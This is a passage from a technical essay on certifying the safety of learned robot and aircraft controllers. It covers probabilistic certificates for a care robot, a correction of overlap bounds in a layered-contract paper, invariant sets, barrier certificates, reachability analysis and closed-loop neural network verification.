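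Their standard would also rule out certifying the functional layer. Three seconds into a run, the robot has 30 ticks of trajectory, and nobody can tell from these whether it will touch somebody at tick 45. A collision would show immediately that the run was unsafe, but the run could be shown to be safe only once it ended, so the standard, applied strictly, would postpone every certificate of safe motion until then.

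Runtime enforcement also depends on claims made in advance. One tool assigned to the functional layer is the control barrier function, a rule that changes a proposed command only as much as needed to keep the state inside a safe set. Engineers trust the rule because of a theorem about all the trajectories that obey it, proved before any particular robot moved. Certification is a different job from enforcement, since a certificate doesn't brake a robot, but enforcement is hard to trust without it.

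Every guarantee derived by analysis depends on a world model, just as a simulation does, which is why Li and colleagues state an explicit assumption relating the model to the machine. Whether a worst-case envelope is too conservative depends on its size, which varies with the machine and its surroundings. Bensalem and colleagues make the general claim that such envelopes are too conservative, but they do not calculate one for their care robot.

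### Four claims about a run

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the different meanings of "certify". Let $A$ be the event "no contact while moving, during this run", $x$ the trajectory, and $\mathcal{F}_t$ everything the robot has observed up to tick $t$.

| Claim | In symbols | Earliest time to make it |
|---|---|---|
| This run was safe | $x \in A$ | After the run |
| Every admissible run is safe | $x \in A$ for all admissible $x$ | Before the run |
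| A run is safe with at least a given probability | $P(A) \ge 1-\delta$ | Before the run |
| This run will turn out safe with a certain probability, given what has happened so far | $P(A \mid \mathcal{F}_t)$ | At tick $t$ |

A proof can cover every admissible run before the system moves, because it requires a description of which trajectories are admissible but not knowledge of which one will occur. The whole trajectory is needed only to judge a finished run. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) is an early example with a learned controller. It treats a simple model of a ground vehicle that follows a path under the control of a neural network. The method uses simulated runs to find a candidate for a boundary that the vehicle never crosses, and a solver then checks the candidate mathematically. Because the simulations are used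 only to find the candidate, the result doesn't depend on their having covered every case, though it does depend on the model of the vehicle.

For a probability fixed in advance, Patil and Tanaka (2021), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, give a method that handles the feedback loop directly. They start with a planned path through a known map and a robot whose motion and sensors are subject to Gaussian noise. A feedback controller steers the robot back towards the path. Because the system is linear, they can work out the joint distribution of the robot's positions at all time steps before it sets off. If $E_t$ is a collision at step $t$, the probability of at least one collision is

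$$P(E_0 \cup E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_T),$$

and they bound it from above and below using only the probabilities of single collisions and of pairs.

Including pairs of steps makes the bounds much more accurate. On 100 planned paths in random environments, Patil and Tanaka compared their bounds with the results of 100,000 simulated runs per path. Adding up the risks of the single steps gave a bound that differed from the simulated probability by 41 percentage points on average. The best upper bound that also used pairs differed by about 9 points and took 2.4 seconds to compute, compared with 47 seconds for the simulations. The obstacles stood still and the noise had a known distribution, so these conditions were much simpler than a corridor with residents in it. Still, the bounds apply to a trajectory-indexed event and can be computed before the robot moves.

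Bensalem and colleagues need a claim of this kind themselves, because they use "guarantee" to mean a bound on a probability and intend $p_{F|OU}$ to be part of a certificate. Three of them had already argued for such claims in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which proposes provable statistical guarantees, arguing that existing methods do not really achieve provable ones. Their objection to certifying a system in advance is therefore sound if it concerns the verdict on a single run, but it conflicts with their own programme if it concerns probabilities.

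### A resident steps out

Suppose the care robot is about to drive down a corridor with doors on both sides. With probability 0.1, a resident steps out in front of it. If that happens, the run is safe with probability 0.95, and otherwise with probability 0.999. Before the robot starts, the probability of a safe run is

$$0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.999 = 0.9941.$$

Once a door opens and a resident steps out, the probability that this run will be safe falls to 0.95. This is consistent with the figure of 0.9941, which already includes such runs. In 10,000 runs, we expect a resident to step out in 1,000, and 50 of those to end in contact. We expect 9 contacts in the other 9,000. The total is 59 contacts, or 0.59% of runs.

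The probability of a safe run can also rise. Suppose the resident is equally likely to appear in either half of the corridor, and the remaining risk of one in a thousand comes entirely from something at the far end. If the robot reaches the middle and the resident has not appeared, the chance that they still will is $0.05/0.95$, about 5.3%, and the probability of a safe run rises to 0.9964. Once the robot has passed the last door, it is 0.999.

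The care home needs the 0.9941 figure to decide whether to buy the robot and to estimate how many incidents to expect each year, while the robot needs the 0.95 figure to decide whether to slow down. The robot passes if the home requires a probability of at least 0.99 averaged over all runs, but fails if the home requires 0.99 in every foreseeable situation, because a resident stepping out is foreseeable. A certificate that states only the average would not show that about 85% of the expected contacts come from the 10% of runs in which a resident steps out.

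If the robot acts on the updated figure, the advance figure changes too. Suppose the robot stops whenever the updated figure falls below 0.99, and stopping raises the probability of a safe run after a resident appears from 0.95 to 0.99. The advance figure then becomes 0.9981. The certificate has to describe the robot together with this stopping rule.

How would the robot obtain the updated figure? Feng, An and Xu (2025), in *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions*, use the definition of conditional probability. During the run, observations arrive that place the state in some region at certain times. Let $q$ be a lower bound on the probability of seeing those observations, and $p$ an upper bound on the probability of seeing them *and* entering an unsafe state. Then

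$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{observations}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{p}{q}.$$

In the corridor, a resident steps out with probability 0.1, and steps out and gets hit with probability 0.005. With these exact values, the probability that a resident who steps out is not hit is $1 - 0.005/0.1 = 0.95$. Feng, An and Xu do the slow part of the calculation before the run and a faster update whenever an observation comes in. They note that the probability may go up or down as observations accumulate.

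The division makes the bound sensitive to small errors in $p$ when the history is unusual. Suppose a resident steps out and then kneels to pick something up, which happens in one run in 1,000, and the true risk of contact is again 5%. The exact $p$ is then 0.00005. If the calculation overestimates it by 0.0005, the guaranteed probability drops from 0.95 to 0.45. In the ordinary case, the same overestimate would lower it only to 0.945. The method also requires disturbances that are independent from one step to the next and follow a known distribution, and a resident's movements satisfy neither condition.

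Other methods obtain the update with less run-time computation or less knowledge of the system. In *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023) use a simplified model at design time to compute, for each state, the probability that the system will stay safe for a fixed period. At run time, the monitor only has to average these probabilities, weighted by how likely the system is to be in each state. Suppose the stored probability is 0.998 for a resident 3 m away and 0.97 for one 1.5 m away. If the tracker puts 80% on the larger distance and 20% on the smaller, the estimated probability of staying safe is 0.9924. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of the tracker's percentages. They tested the method on simulated water tanks.

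*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) presents a method that needs no known model and learns to predict, from camera images, the chance that the system will be safe $k$ steps from now. A bound on the prediction error holds for a stated share of the predictions. Safety at step $k$ is a weaker claim than safety throughout the next $k$ steps, because a robot that hits somebody at step 5 may well be in a safe state at step 10.

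A proof for all runs can also be combined with an updated probability. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, start with a closed-loop system already proved safe under certain assumptions. They build a monitor for each assumption that estimates during the run how likely it is to hold, then combine the estimates into an overall confidence in the proof. For the care robot, the proof might assume a dry floor and a working detector. The proof stays the same throughout the run, and only the confidence that it applies changes.

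### Conditioning on something that is still happening

Case B turns on whether a conditional probability makes sense when its condition depends on the trajectory. The definition is

$$P(F \mid O) = \frac{P(F \cap O)}{P(O)},$$

and it requires only that $F$ and $O$ be events in the same probability space and that $P(O)$ be above zero. It contains no requirement about when anyone finds out whether $O$ has occurred.

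Let $O$ be the event that the floor stays dry and the corridor stays lit for the whole run. Nobody can know this before the run is over. Suppose that $O$ held in 9,000 of 10,000 test runs, and that 8,955 of those had no contact. The estimate of $P(F \mid O)$ is 0.995, and an assessor could write it on a certificate before run 10,001. (Whether test runs resemble one another closely enough for such counting is a separate statistical problem.)

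Conditioning on a history that grows from tick to tick is equally well defined. At every tick, $P(A \mid \mathcal{F}_t)$ is a number that depends only on what the robot has observed by then. Its average over everything the robot might observe next equals its present value, just as 0.95 and 0.999 averaged to 0.9941. The sequence of these values is therefore a martingale. It starts at the advance probability, and if the robot's observations eventually show whether there was contact, it ends at 1 for a safe run and at 0 for an unsafe one.

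The recommended three-layer design also uses a condition that depends on the trajectory, which Case B treats as a defect. By the paper's own definition, the operational layer guarantees, among other things, that "execution remains within" the ODD. That depends on where the robot goes and on whether somebody switches off the light along the way. If a trajectory-indexed condition made $p_{F|OU}$ undefined, it would be undefined in this design as well. Bensalem and colleagues could redefine the guarantee as "the robot was inside its ODD at the moment of the check". The condition would then be settled before actuation, but the functional layer could no longer assume that the robot stays inside the ODD afterwards.

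Theories of contracts have handled conditions of this sort for some time. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) defines a contract's assumption and guarantee as sets of whole runs. A manufacturer gives a supplier the contract and a probability distribution over the histories of certain inputs, and asks for a component with which, say, 90% of runs satisfy the contract. This percentage is set before any run takes place. The 2026 paper cites a later version of this theory as a foundation for its own contracts.

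Delahaye and Caillaud's level counts a run that violates the assumption as satisfying the contract. Suppose the care robot is inside its ODD in half of its runs, and 2% of all runs end in contact while the ODD holds. The contract then has a level of 0.98, but the probability of no contact *given* the ODD is 0.96. A certificate should make clear which of these numbers it reports.

When Delahaye and Caillaud combine two components, the levels multiply if the components have separate random inputs and neither controls an input that the other treats as random. A resident who hurries when the robot approaches violates the second condition, because the robot influences her. The contract would have to model how she reacts or hold for anything she might do.

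In a merged component, the ODD verdict and the safety of the motion may depend on each other. For example, the ODD check may work only if the robot keeps to its speed limit, because the camera's images blur at higher speeds, while the robot keeps to the limit only if the check works. This circularity is harmless if each depends only on the other's past, because when both hold at one tick, both hold at the next, and so on through the run. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), a paper on verifying computer networks, traces the use of such induction to justify circular contracts back to work by Misra and Chandy in 1981. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses contracts in which, at every time step, a component may rely on its assumption and must deliver its guarantee. An assumption can therefore cover the whole trajectory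 without invalidating the contracts.

Bensalem and colleagues still have a good practical case for keeping the verdicts separate. If the robot brushes against a resident in the dimly lit corridor to Room 12, and the operational layer recorded "inside the ODD, at most 0.5 m/s" before the robot entered, an investigator can check whether that verdict was correct for the light level at the time, and then whether the functional layer kept to the limit. A single network that took in images and put out only motor commands would leave no verdict to check. Separate verdicts also let one team retest the ODD check without retesting the motion.

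A verdict can have these advantages without staying fixed for the whole run. In their design, the operational layer also sets a maximum time the robot may act before the next checkpoint. A verdict could hold for, say, ten seconds at a time, with each renewal recorded in the log. The condition would then be fixed at the start of each interval, and the functional layer would need a guarantee that covers the interval, including any chance that the robot leaves its ODD before the interval ends.

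These arguments concern audit and responsibility, and they do not show that a merged design is impossible to certify. The paper's reply is that a merged component with separately checkable verdicts inside it is really a three-stage design with hidden boundaries. This makes the claim hard to refute, because any merged design that worked would count as a three-stage one. It also reduces the claim to little more than advice to make the internal checks visible.

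### Checking the bounds

Bensalem and colleagues illustrate a possible certificate with numbers for the care robot. The user, operational and functional layers deliver their guarantees with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, so they fail with probabilities 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. Any two layers fail together with probability 0.02, and all three with probability 0.004. The paper derives four figures, B1 to B4, for the probability that the whole system is safe, but one of them is not the kind of bound the paper says it is.

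| Figure | How to calculate it | Value | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1 minus the sum of the failure probabilities | 0.770 | A valid lower bound |
| B2 | B1 plus all three pairwise overlaps | 0.830 | An upper bound, presented as a lower bound |
| Hunter–Worsley (not in the paper) | B1 plus the two largest pairwise overlaps | 0.810 | A valid lower bound |
| B3 | 1 minus the exact probability of any failure | 0.826 | Exact for the stated overlaps |
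| B4 | $0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96$ | 0.857 | Exact only for different overlaps |

B1 is safe because the sum $0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.23$ can only overstate the probability that something fails. It counts a run twice if two layers fail and three times if all three fail. B2 subtracts the pairwise overlaps, which gives $0.23 - 0.06 = 0.17$. But a run in which all three layers fail belongs to three pairs, so B2 counts it three times and subtracts it three times, leaving it out of the total. Adding these runs back gives the true probability of a failure, $0.17 + 0.004 = 0.174$. B2 therefore overstates the system's safety as 0.830 instead of 0.826. This is an instance of Bonferroni's second-order inequality, which Patil and Tanaka correctly list as a lower bound on the probability that something fails, and hence an upper bound on safety.

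A valid lower bound from the same information subtracts fewer overlaps. *Tree Bounds for Sums of Bernoulli Random Variables* (2019) attributes it to Hunter in 1976 and Worsley in 1982:

$$P(F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_n) \;\le\; \sum_i P(F_i) - \max_{T} \sum_{(i,j)\in T} P(F_i \cap F_j).$$

Here $T$ is a *spanning tree*, a set of pairs that links all the events without forming a loop. For three layers, any two of the three pairs form one. A run in which all three layers fail is counted three times and subtracted twice, so it still counts once. The failure probability is at most $0.23 - 0.04 = 0.19$, and the system is safe with probability at least 0.81. If the probability of a triple failure is unknown, the given overlaps allow a safety probability anywhere from 0.81 to 0.83.

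An error of 0.004 would hardly matter, but B2 can be off by more. Bensalem and colleagues also tabulate B2 for a pairwise overlap of 0.03, meaning that each pair of layers fails together in 3% of runs, and report a value of 0.860. The user layer fails in only 5% of runs, so its 3% overlaps with the other two layers must share at least 1% of runs, and the true value cannot exceed 0.85. If one faulty language model brings down all three layers whenever it brings down two, which is the situation that worries them most, the true value is 0.83. They say B2 remains a valid lower bound up to an overlap of about 0.077, but a layer that fails in 5% of runs cannot fail jointly with another in 7.7% of them.

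B3 and B4 conflict in a different way. Both are exact expressions for the same probability, so consistent inputs must give the same answer, but B3 gives 0.826 and B4 gives 0.857. The stated overlaps imply that the operational layer succeeds with probability 0.916 when the user layer has succeeded, and the functional layer with probability 0.949 when both have. Multiplying these by 0.95 gives 0.826 again. For B4, the paper instead uses 0.94 and 0.96, assuming that the earlier checks remove plans that would cause trouble later. With the stated success rates, 0.94 would require the user and operational layers to fail together in 4.3% of runs, more than twice the 2% assumed for B3. No figure for triple failures could reconcile the two results, because 0.857 lies outside the range from 0.81 to 0.83.

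The inconsistency affects one of the paper's conclusions. The paper compares 0.857 with 0.787, the product of the three separate success rates, and describes the difference of 7 percentage points as the potential value of checking upstream. With the overlaps used for B3, the difference is about 4 points. The mistakes do not undermine the idea of layered contracts, because the formulas for B1, B3 and B4 are correct and fixing B2 takes one line. They would matter a good deal on a real certificate, where using an upper bound instead of a lower one could let an unsafe system pass.

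The paper describes its inputs as illustrative and reports no experiments, so none of these numbers comes from a care robot. The 0.92 for the functional layer is a judgement informed by published work on other robots, and the remaining 8% is meant to cover problems such as erratic actuators and the rearranged furniture in Room 18. Bensalem and colleagues call the bounds a target for certification and not yet a usable certificate, mainly because they know of no established way to estimate the conditional probabilities from runs whose steps depend on one another.

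## Can a control loop be proved safe for every trajectory in advance?

Yes, we can prove safety for a model of the loop that limits what the surroundings can do, without checking each trajectory. The proof needs an *invariant set*, a set of states that the loop never leaves once inside, and this set must contain no unsafe state. For the care robot, pen and paper are enough to find one.

### A set the robot never leaves

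Let $g$ be the gap between the robot and the resident, and $v$ the robot's speed. The robot brakes at $b = 1$ m/s², accelerates at up to $0.5$ m/s² and decides what to do every $\tau = 0.1$ s. We assume the resident may do anything except approach faster than $V = 1.6$ m/s, a brisk walk.

A robot that brakes from speed $v$ stops after $v/b$ seconds. By then it has travelled $v^2/2b$, and the resident has walked at most $Vv/b$ towards it. The gap it needs is therefore

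$$d(v) = \frac{v^2}{2b} + \frac{Vv}{b}.$$

The set $S$ contains every state in which the robot stands still or $g \ge d(v)$. To remain in $S$, the robot follows one rule. Before it applies an acceleration $a$, it calculates its speed at the next tick and the smallest gap that could then be left:

$$v' = v + a\tau, \qquad g' = g - \left(v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2\right) - V\tau.$$

If $g' \ge d(v')$, it may go ahead. Otherwise, it brakes as hard as it can, or stays put if it is already stopped.

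Suppose the robot is in $S$ at some tick. If it passes the check, it is still in $S$ at the next tick, because that is what the check tests. If it brakes, then in a short time $\Delta t$ the gap shrinks by at most $(v+V)\Delta t$. Meanwhile the speed falls by $b\,\Delta t$, which lowers the required gap $d(v)$ by the same amount, $(v+V)\Delta t$. The gap therefore stays sufficient until the robot stands still. Either way the robot is in $S$ at the next tick, and so at the tick after that, for as long as the run lasts. Since $d(v)$ is above zero whenever the robot moves, it never touches the resident while moving. (This also holds between ticks. While the robot speeds up, the gap is never smaller than its worst-case value at the end of the tick.)

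A robot moving at 1.0 m/s accelerates for one more tick, moving 0.10 m and reaching 1.05 m/s. It then needs 1.05 s and 0.55 m to stop. If the resident is standing still, a gap of 0.65 m is enough. If she is approaching at 1.6 m/s, she covers 1.84 m in the 1.15 s before the robot stops, so the robot needs a gap of 2.49 m.

She could walk in infinitely many ways, hesitating, turning round or speeding up. Proving the worst walk safe covers them all, because every other walk leaves a larger gap.

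### The cost of assuming the worst

Nearly three quarters of the 2.49 m allows for walking that the resident will probably not do. As a result, the robot has to slow down much earlier than necessary when it approaches someone who is standing still. It may hold 1.0 m/s until it is 2.36 m away, and then it takes about 5 seconds to get within 0.3 m of her. If it could rely on her to stand still, it would take about 2 seconds. If it has stopped with someone 0.15 m in front of it, it is not allowed to start moving again until she moves away.

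Taking five seconds instead of two is acceptable in a care home, but doors are a bigger problem. The proof holds only for runs that start in $S$, and a resident who steps out 1 m ahead of a robot moving at 1.0 m/s immediately puts the system outside $S$. To keep the guarantee, the robot must treat every closed door as if someone is about to come through it. If the nearest place where a person can appear is always 1 m ahead, the robot's top speed is 0.44 m/s. Certifying a higher speed requires a further assumption, for example that residents take at least a second to come through a door, and someone must then show that they do.

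So the worst-case envelope is useful here but restrictive, and its size depends mostly on $V$. At $V = 1.0$ m/s the robot would need 1.80 m instead of 2.49 m, but the guarantee would not cover anyone who walks faster.

### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* describes an invariant set by means of a function. Galarza-Jimenez, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Trajectory-Based Safety of Monotone Systems*, state the conditions for a loop that moves from state $x$ to $F(x,w)$ under a disturbance $w$. A function $B$ is a robust barrier certificate if

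- $B(x) \le 0$ in every starting state,
- $B(x) > 0$ in every unsafe state, and
- $B(F(x,w)) \le B(x)$ for every state and every permitted disturbance.

A run then starts at or below zero and can never rise above it, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

For the corridor, the function $B = \max(0,\, d(v)-g)$ meets all three conditions, if we count the gap $g$ as zero once the robot and the person are in contact. It is zero everywhere in $S$, and outside $S$ the rule makes the robot brake, so the shortfall $d(v)-g$ cannot grow. The shortfall alone meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because it rises whenever the robot drives towards somebody far away, even though that is safe.

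For a more complicated machine, engineers usually fix the form of the function, such as a polynomial or a small neural network, and let a computer search for the coefficients. The hard part comes afterwards, when they have to show that the third condition holds in every state and not only in the states they sampled. (Engineers can also use such functions while the robot runs, to correct individual commands.)

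Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, avoid the search for an invariant set where control engineers have already found one. Their method begins with a *control envelope*, a rule that permits many commands and has been proved safe for unlimited time. The corridor rule is such an envelope, and their running example, a car following another car, has nearly the same structure. They then check only that, in every state of the invariant set, the neural network gives a command the envelope permits. If it does, the envelope's safety proof also applies to the network.

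This helps because the second step involves no trajectory. For the care robot, a verifier would have to show that the acceleration the network outputs passes the check for every pair $(g,v)$ in $S$, which concerns only the inputs and outputs of one function. This is still hard because $d(v)$ contains $v^2$ and the standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues built a tool that splits the nonlinear question into linear ones and treats the remaining cases exactly. The largest networks they verified had 270 neurons. They report that earlier work on unlimited-time guarantees in similar settings handled networks of at most 30 neurons.

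In one of their case studies, a network they had trained to steer an airship in gusty wind did very well on average, but verification showed it was unsafe in large parts of its input space. Only unlikely gusts caused the failures, and ordinary test runs had not revealed them.

### Computing the largest safe set

When nobody knows an invariant set, *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* can compute one. It treats the future as a game in which the controller tries to stay safe and the disturbance tries to prevent it. Let $\ell(x)$ be a number that is negative exactly in the unsafe states. Working backwards from the last of $N$ ticks, with $V_N = \ell$, one calculates

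$$V_k(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_u \min_d V_{k+1}\big(F(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

If $V_0(x) \ge 0$, the system can stay safe for $N$ ticks from $x$ whatever the disturbance. The method takes its name from its continuous version, which is a partial differential equation. One can analyse a particular controller instead of the best possible one by replacing the maximum over $u$ with that controller's command.

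In the corridor, this calculation would return the set $S$ again, because the best the robot can do is brake hard and the worst the resident can do is approach directly at full speed. Its advantages are that it needs no clever guess and, apart from grid error, excludes no safe states.

The grid also limits how many state variables the method can handle. With 100 grid points per variable, the corridor's gap and speed give 10,000 cells. A pole balanced on a cart has four variables and needs 100 million cells. A quadrotor with twelve would need $10^{24}$, which is a trillion terabytes at one byte per cell. In practice, grid calculations rarely go beyond about six variables. Researchers have replaced the grid with neural networks that approximate $V$, but the approximation then needs to be verified.

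### Following the loop forwards

Most tools for neural-network controllers prove safety only for a limited time and do not try to find the largest safe set. They start with a box of possible starting states and compute a set guaranteed to contain every command the network can output for that box. They feed this set into the equations of motion to get a set containing every state possible one control period later, then repeat the procedure from there. If none of these sets of states includes an unsafe state, every trajectory from the box is safe up to the end of the calculation.

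Each computed set has to be a little larger than the exact one, which is too complicated to store. The excess carries into the next step, where the loop may magnify it. After enough steps the computed set can be enormous even though the real trajectories stay close together. The usual remedy is to split the starting box into smaller ones and analyse each separately, which takes more computing time.

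Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe what the current tools can do. In this yearly friendly competition, four teams applied their tools, called CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, to 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. Five of the benchmarks give a fair idea of the range:

| Controlled system | State variables | Time covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
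| Car following a braking car | 6 | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor reaching and holding a height | 12 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 3,466 s |
| Robot driving round an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | CROWN-Reach proved it in 135 s and CORA in 412 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | CORA proved it in 227 s for a smaller starting box |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No tool proved it for the full starting box |

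The quadrotor, with a network of three hidden layers of 64 neurons each, is the largest system in the set that any tool proved safe. CROWN-Reach split the starting box into 1,024 pieces to prove it. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting box a hundred times narrower in each of six directions, a trillionth of the volume.

The number of state variables matters less here than it does for a grid. The docking problem has only four and remains unsolved, mainly because its speed limit depends nonlinearly on distance. The spacecraft behaves well in simulation, but the set CORA computes grows uncontrollably. The cart-pole problem is hard because its controller acts every 0.02 s, so ten seconds require 500 passes through the network.

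The training method greatly affected how long verification took. For the robot that drives round an obstacle, the organisers also supplied a second network of the same size, trained on whole sets of nearby states instead of single points. CORA needed 412 s to verify the ordinary network and 2.3 s to verify this one. A manufacturer who wants a proof should therefore plan for it before training the network.

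Sasaki and colleagues report that the solved and unsolved cases are essentially the same as in 2025. JuliaReach has become much faster on several benchmarks, while the other three tools take about as long as before. All the networks have fewer than about 1,000 neurons, and none takes a camera image as input. The time horizons are also short compared with real use. The care robot may need several minutes to reach a room, and a guarantee for the first five seconds would not help much unless the robot ended them back in the starting box. In that case, the argument could start again, and the box and the sets after it would together form an invariant set.

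### The collision-avoidance networks

The most closely studied learned controllers in this field come from ACAS X, a family of systems that advise aircraft how to avoid each other. The original design was a large lookup table, and researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in far less memory. Many papers have since verified properties of these networks in isolation, such as "if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network commands a turn", but a network can satisfy every such property and still steer two aircraft into each other.

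*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines the whole control loop for the version of ACAS Xu that advises unmanned aircraft to turn left or right. This version chooses among 45 neural networks based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height. The analysis assumes favorable conditions: perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

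They worked backwards from the unsafe states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 ft apart at the same height, and divided these into about 1.3 million pieces. For each piece, they computed which states could have led to it one second earlier, kept those in which the networks would have given the advice needed for that transition, and repeated the step. A chain that reached back to a state in which the aircraft were still out of range of each other was a collision course. To make this feasible, they rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the networks, so they only had to run each network on a finite list of inputs.

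They usually found a collision course within a minute, and when they replayed it with the original, unrounded networks, the aircraft still came within 500 ft. In one case, the system's own aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's straight path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice flipped from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision, when the measured bearing jumped from $-180°$ to $180°$.

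Random simulation would have been a poor substitute for the backward search. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters between aircraft at equal height and found that about one in 88,000 was unsafe. In another 150 million encounters, where the aircraft also approached each other vertically, about one in 21 million was unsafe. The own aircraft flew no faster than 343 ft/s in any of these unsafe vertical cases, while the backward search found an unsafe case at 964 ft/s.

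The rounded system has been proved safe for part of the speed range, with the own aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a 128-processor server. But 1,000 ft/s is about 1,100 km/h, faster than an airliner, so the proof applies to few flights that an unmanned aircraft would make. It also holds only for the networks with the rounding step in front of them, at one-second intervals. A manufacturer who wanted to rely on it would have to install the rounding step in the aircraft.

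For the version that advises climbing or descending, Teuber and colleagues used an envelope that other researchers had already proved safe. They covered the full range of inputs for encounters with intruders in level flight. When the advice already in force is "do not climb" or "do not descend", the network's next advice never leads to a collision, however long the encounter lasts, provided that it starts in the invariant set. Each of these proofs took about 20 minutes. When any of the six stronger instructions to climb or descend is in force, the network is unsafe in some states, and the tool took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours to list them all. In one example, the network told the pilot to climb and then reversed the instruction, which led to a near-collision six seconds later. The results do not cover the advice "clear of conflict". For intruders that climb or descend, a partial search found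 unsafe cases after the two mild instructions as well.

Sasaki and colleagues include the same vertical system among their benchmarks, with a starting height difference known to within 4 ft and ten seconds of flight. The tools decide each case in under half a second, and the results depend heavily on the assumed pilot response. When the own aircraft starts with a descent of 22.5 ft/s, the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always chooses the middle one of the permitted accelerations, but not if the pilot always chooses the least favourable one.

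These are early research networks, not the systems that aircraft carry, so the collisions are not evidence about aviation today. Finding them does show that closed-loop verification of a real design is feasible for moderate-sized networks. In this case, it revealed faults that a decade of studying the networks individually could easily have missed.

### Bounding the probability of ever leaving

Worst-case proofs need a limit on every disturbance. Some disturbances have no limit, or one so large that no controller could handle it. In those cases, one can replace the guarantee that the system never becomes unsafe with a probability that it stays safe for the whole run.

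Section by section, a run gives many chances to fail, and adding up the risk of each tick is wasteful. A *supermartingale* avoids this. It is a quantity $M_t$ whose expected value at the next tick, given everything so far, is at most its present value. If it is also never negative, Ville's inequality (after the mathematician Jean Ville) states that

$$P\Big(\max_t M_t \ge c\Big) \le \frac{M_0}{c}.$$

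To certify a loop, one looks for a function of its state that is never negative, is small at the start and large in every unsafe state, and doesn't grow on average. Such a function limits the probability that the loop ever reaches an unsafe state. In the same way, a gambler who starts with €10 in a fair game and can't borrow has at most a 10% chance of ever holding €100, no matter how long they play.

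The care robot keeps to the middle of the corridor by removing a tenth of its offset $e_k$ at each tick. Suppose that random pushes $w_k$ with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 cm also act on it, so that $e_{k+1} = 0.9\,e_k + w_k$, and the wall is 30 cm away. If the robot starts in the middle, how likely is it to touch the wall in a one-minute run of 600 ticks?

The expected value of $e_{k+1}^2$ is $0.81\,e_k^2 + 1$, which is at most $e_k^2 + 1$. Therefore $M_k = e_k^2 + (600-k)$ is a supermartingale that starts at 600. Touching the wall means $e^2 \ge 900$, so the probability of touching it is at most $600/900$, or 67%, which is a valid bound but too loose to be useful.

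If we also know that the pushes are independent and normally distributed, a different function gives a much tighter bound. In that case $M_k = 0.9^k \exp(0.095\,e_k^2)$ is a supermartingale that starts at 1. If the robot touches the wall, even at the last tick, $M_k$ is at least $0.9^{600}\exp(85.5)$, which is about five billion, so the probability of touching the wall is below one in a billion. The robot is the same in both calculations, but the second uses the shape of the distribution, including how rare very large pushes are. If that assumption is wrong, we are left with the 67% bound.

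Kim, Back and colleagues (2026), in *Making Task Abstractions Executable*, met the same weakness in simulated robot tasks, such as pressing a switch, passing through a door and reaching a goal. They measure the tracking error by a function $V(e)$ whose expected value rises by at most $\beta$ per step. Over $H$ steps, the error then stays below

$$\rho = \frac{E[V(e_0)] + H\beta}{\delta}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. They use this limit to decide, for instance, how wide the door must be. With layouts adjusted in this way, all 300 test runs succeeded for each of the two adjustment methods. Yet the certificate guaranteed only a 50% chance of success. At a permitted risk of 20% or less, parts of the test that no change of layout could influence failed, and the method gave no certificate.

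The discrepancy arises because the formula uses the mean and spread of the disturbances but not the shape of their distribution, so reducing $\delta$ from 0.5 to 0.05 makes $\rho$ ten times as large and the allowance for tracking error about three times as wide. Failing to qualify for a certificate like this is weak evidence that a system is dangerous.

The time limit is also essential in both examples. If random pushes of unlimited size never stop, the robot will eventually touch the wall with probability 1. A useful bound for unlimited time requires disturbances that are bounded or die away.

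### Cameras in the loop

The controllers discussed so far take a few numbers as input. A camera produces perhaps a million, and no equation describes how a corridor or a runway turns into pixels, so a closed-loop proof needs a substitute for the camera.

Researchers have studied this problem using TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing. It uses images from a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off. A simple controller steers using these estimates.

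Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a second network to generate a plausible runway image from the aircraft's position, its heading and a few extra numbers that account for other variation. They joined this generator to the controller's network. The combined network takes only a few numbers as input, so existing closed-loop tools can handle it. Using those tools, the researchers could guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre.

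The guarantee covers every image that the generator can produce, but not images with a wet runway, a long shadow or a smear on the lens unless the generator can produce those too. Katz and colleagues therefore also measured how well the generated images cover a set of plausible ones. That measurement is statistical, so although the proof for the generator is exact, the guarantee for the aircraft is only as strong as the sample of images used.

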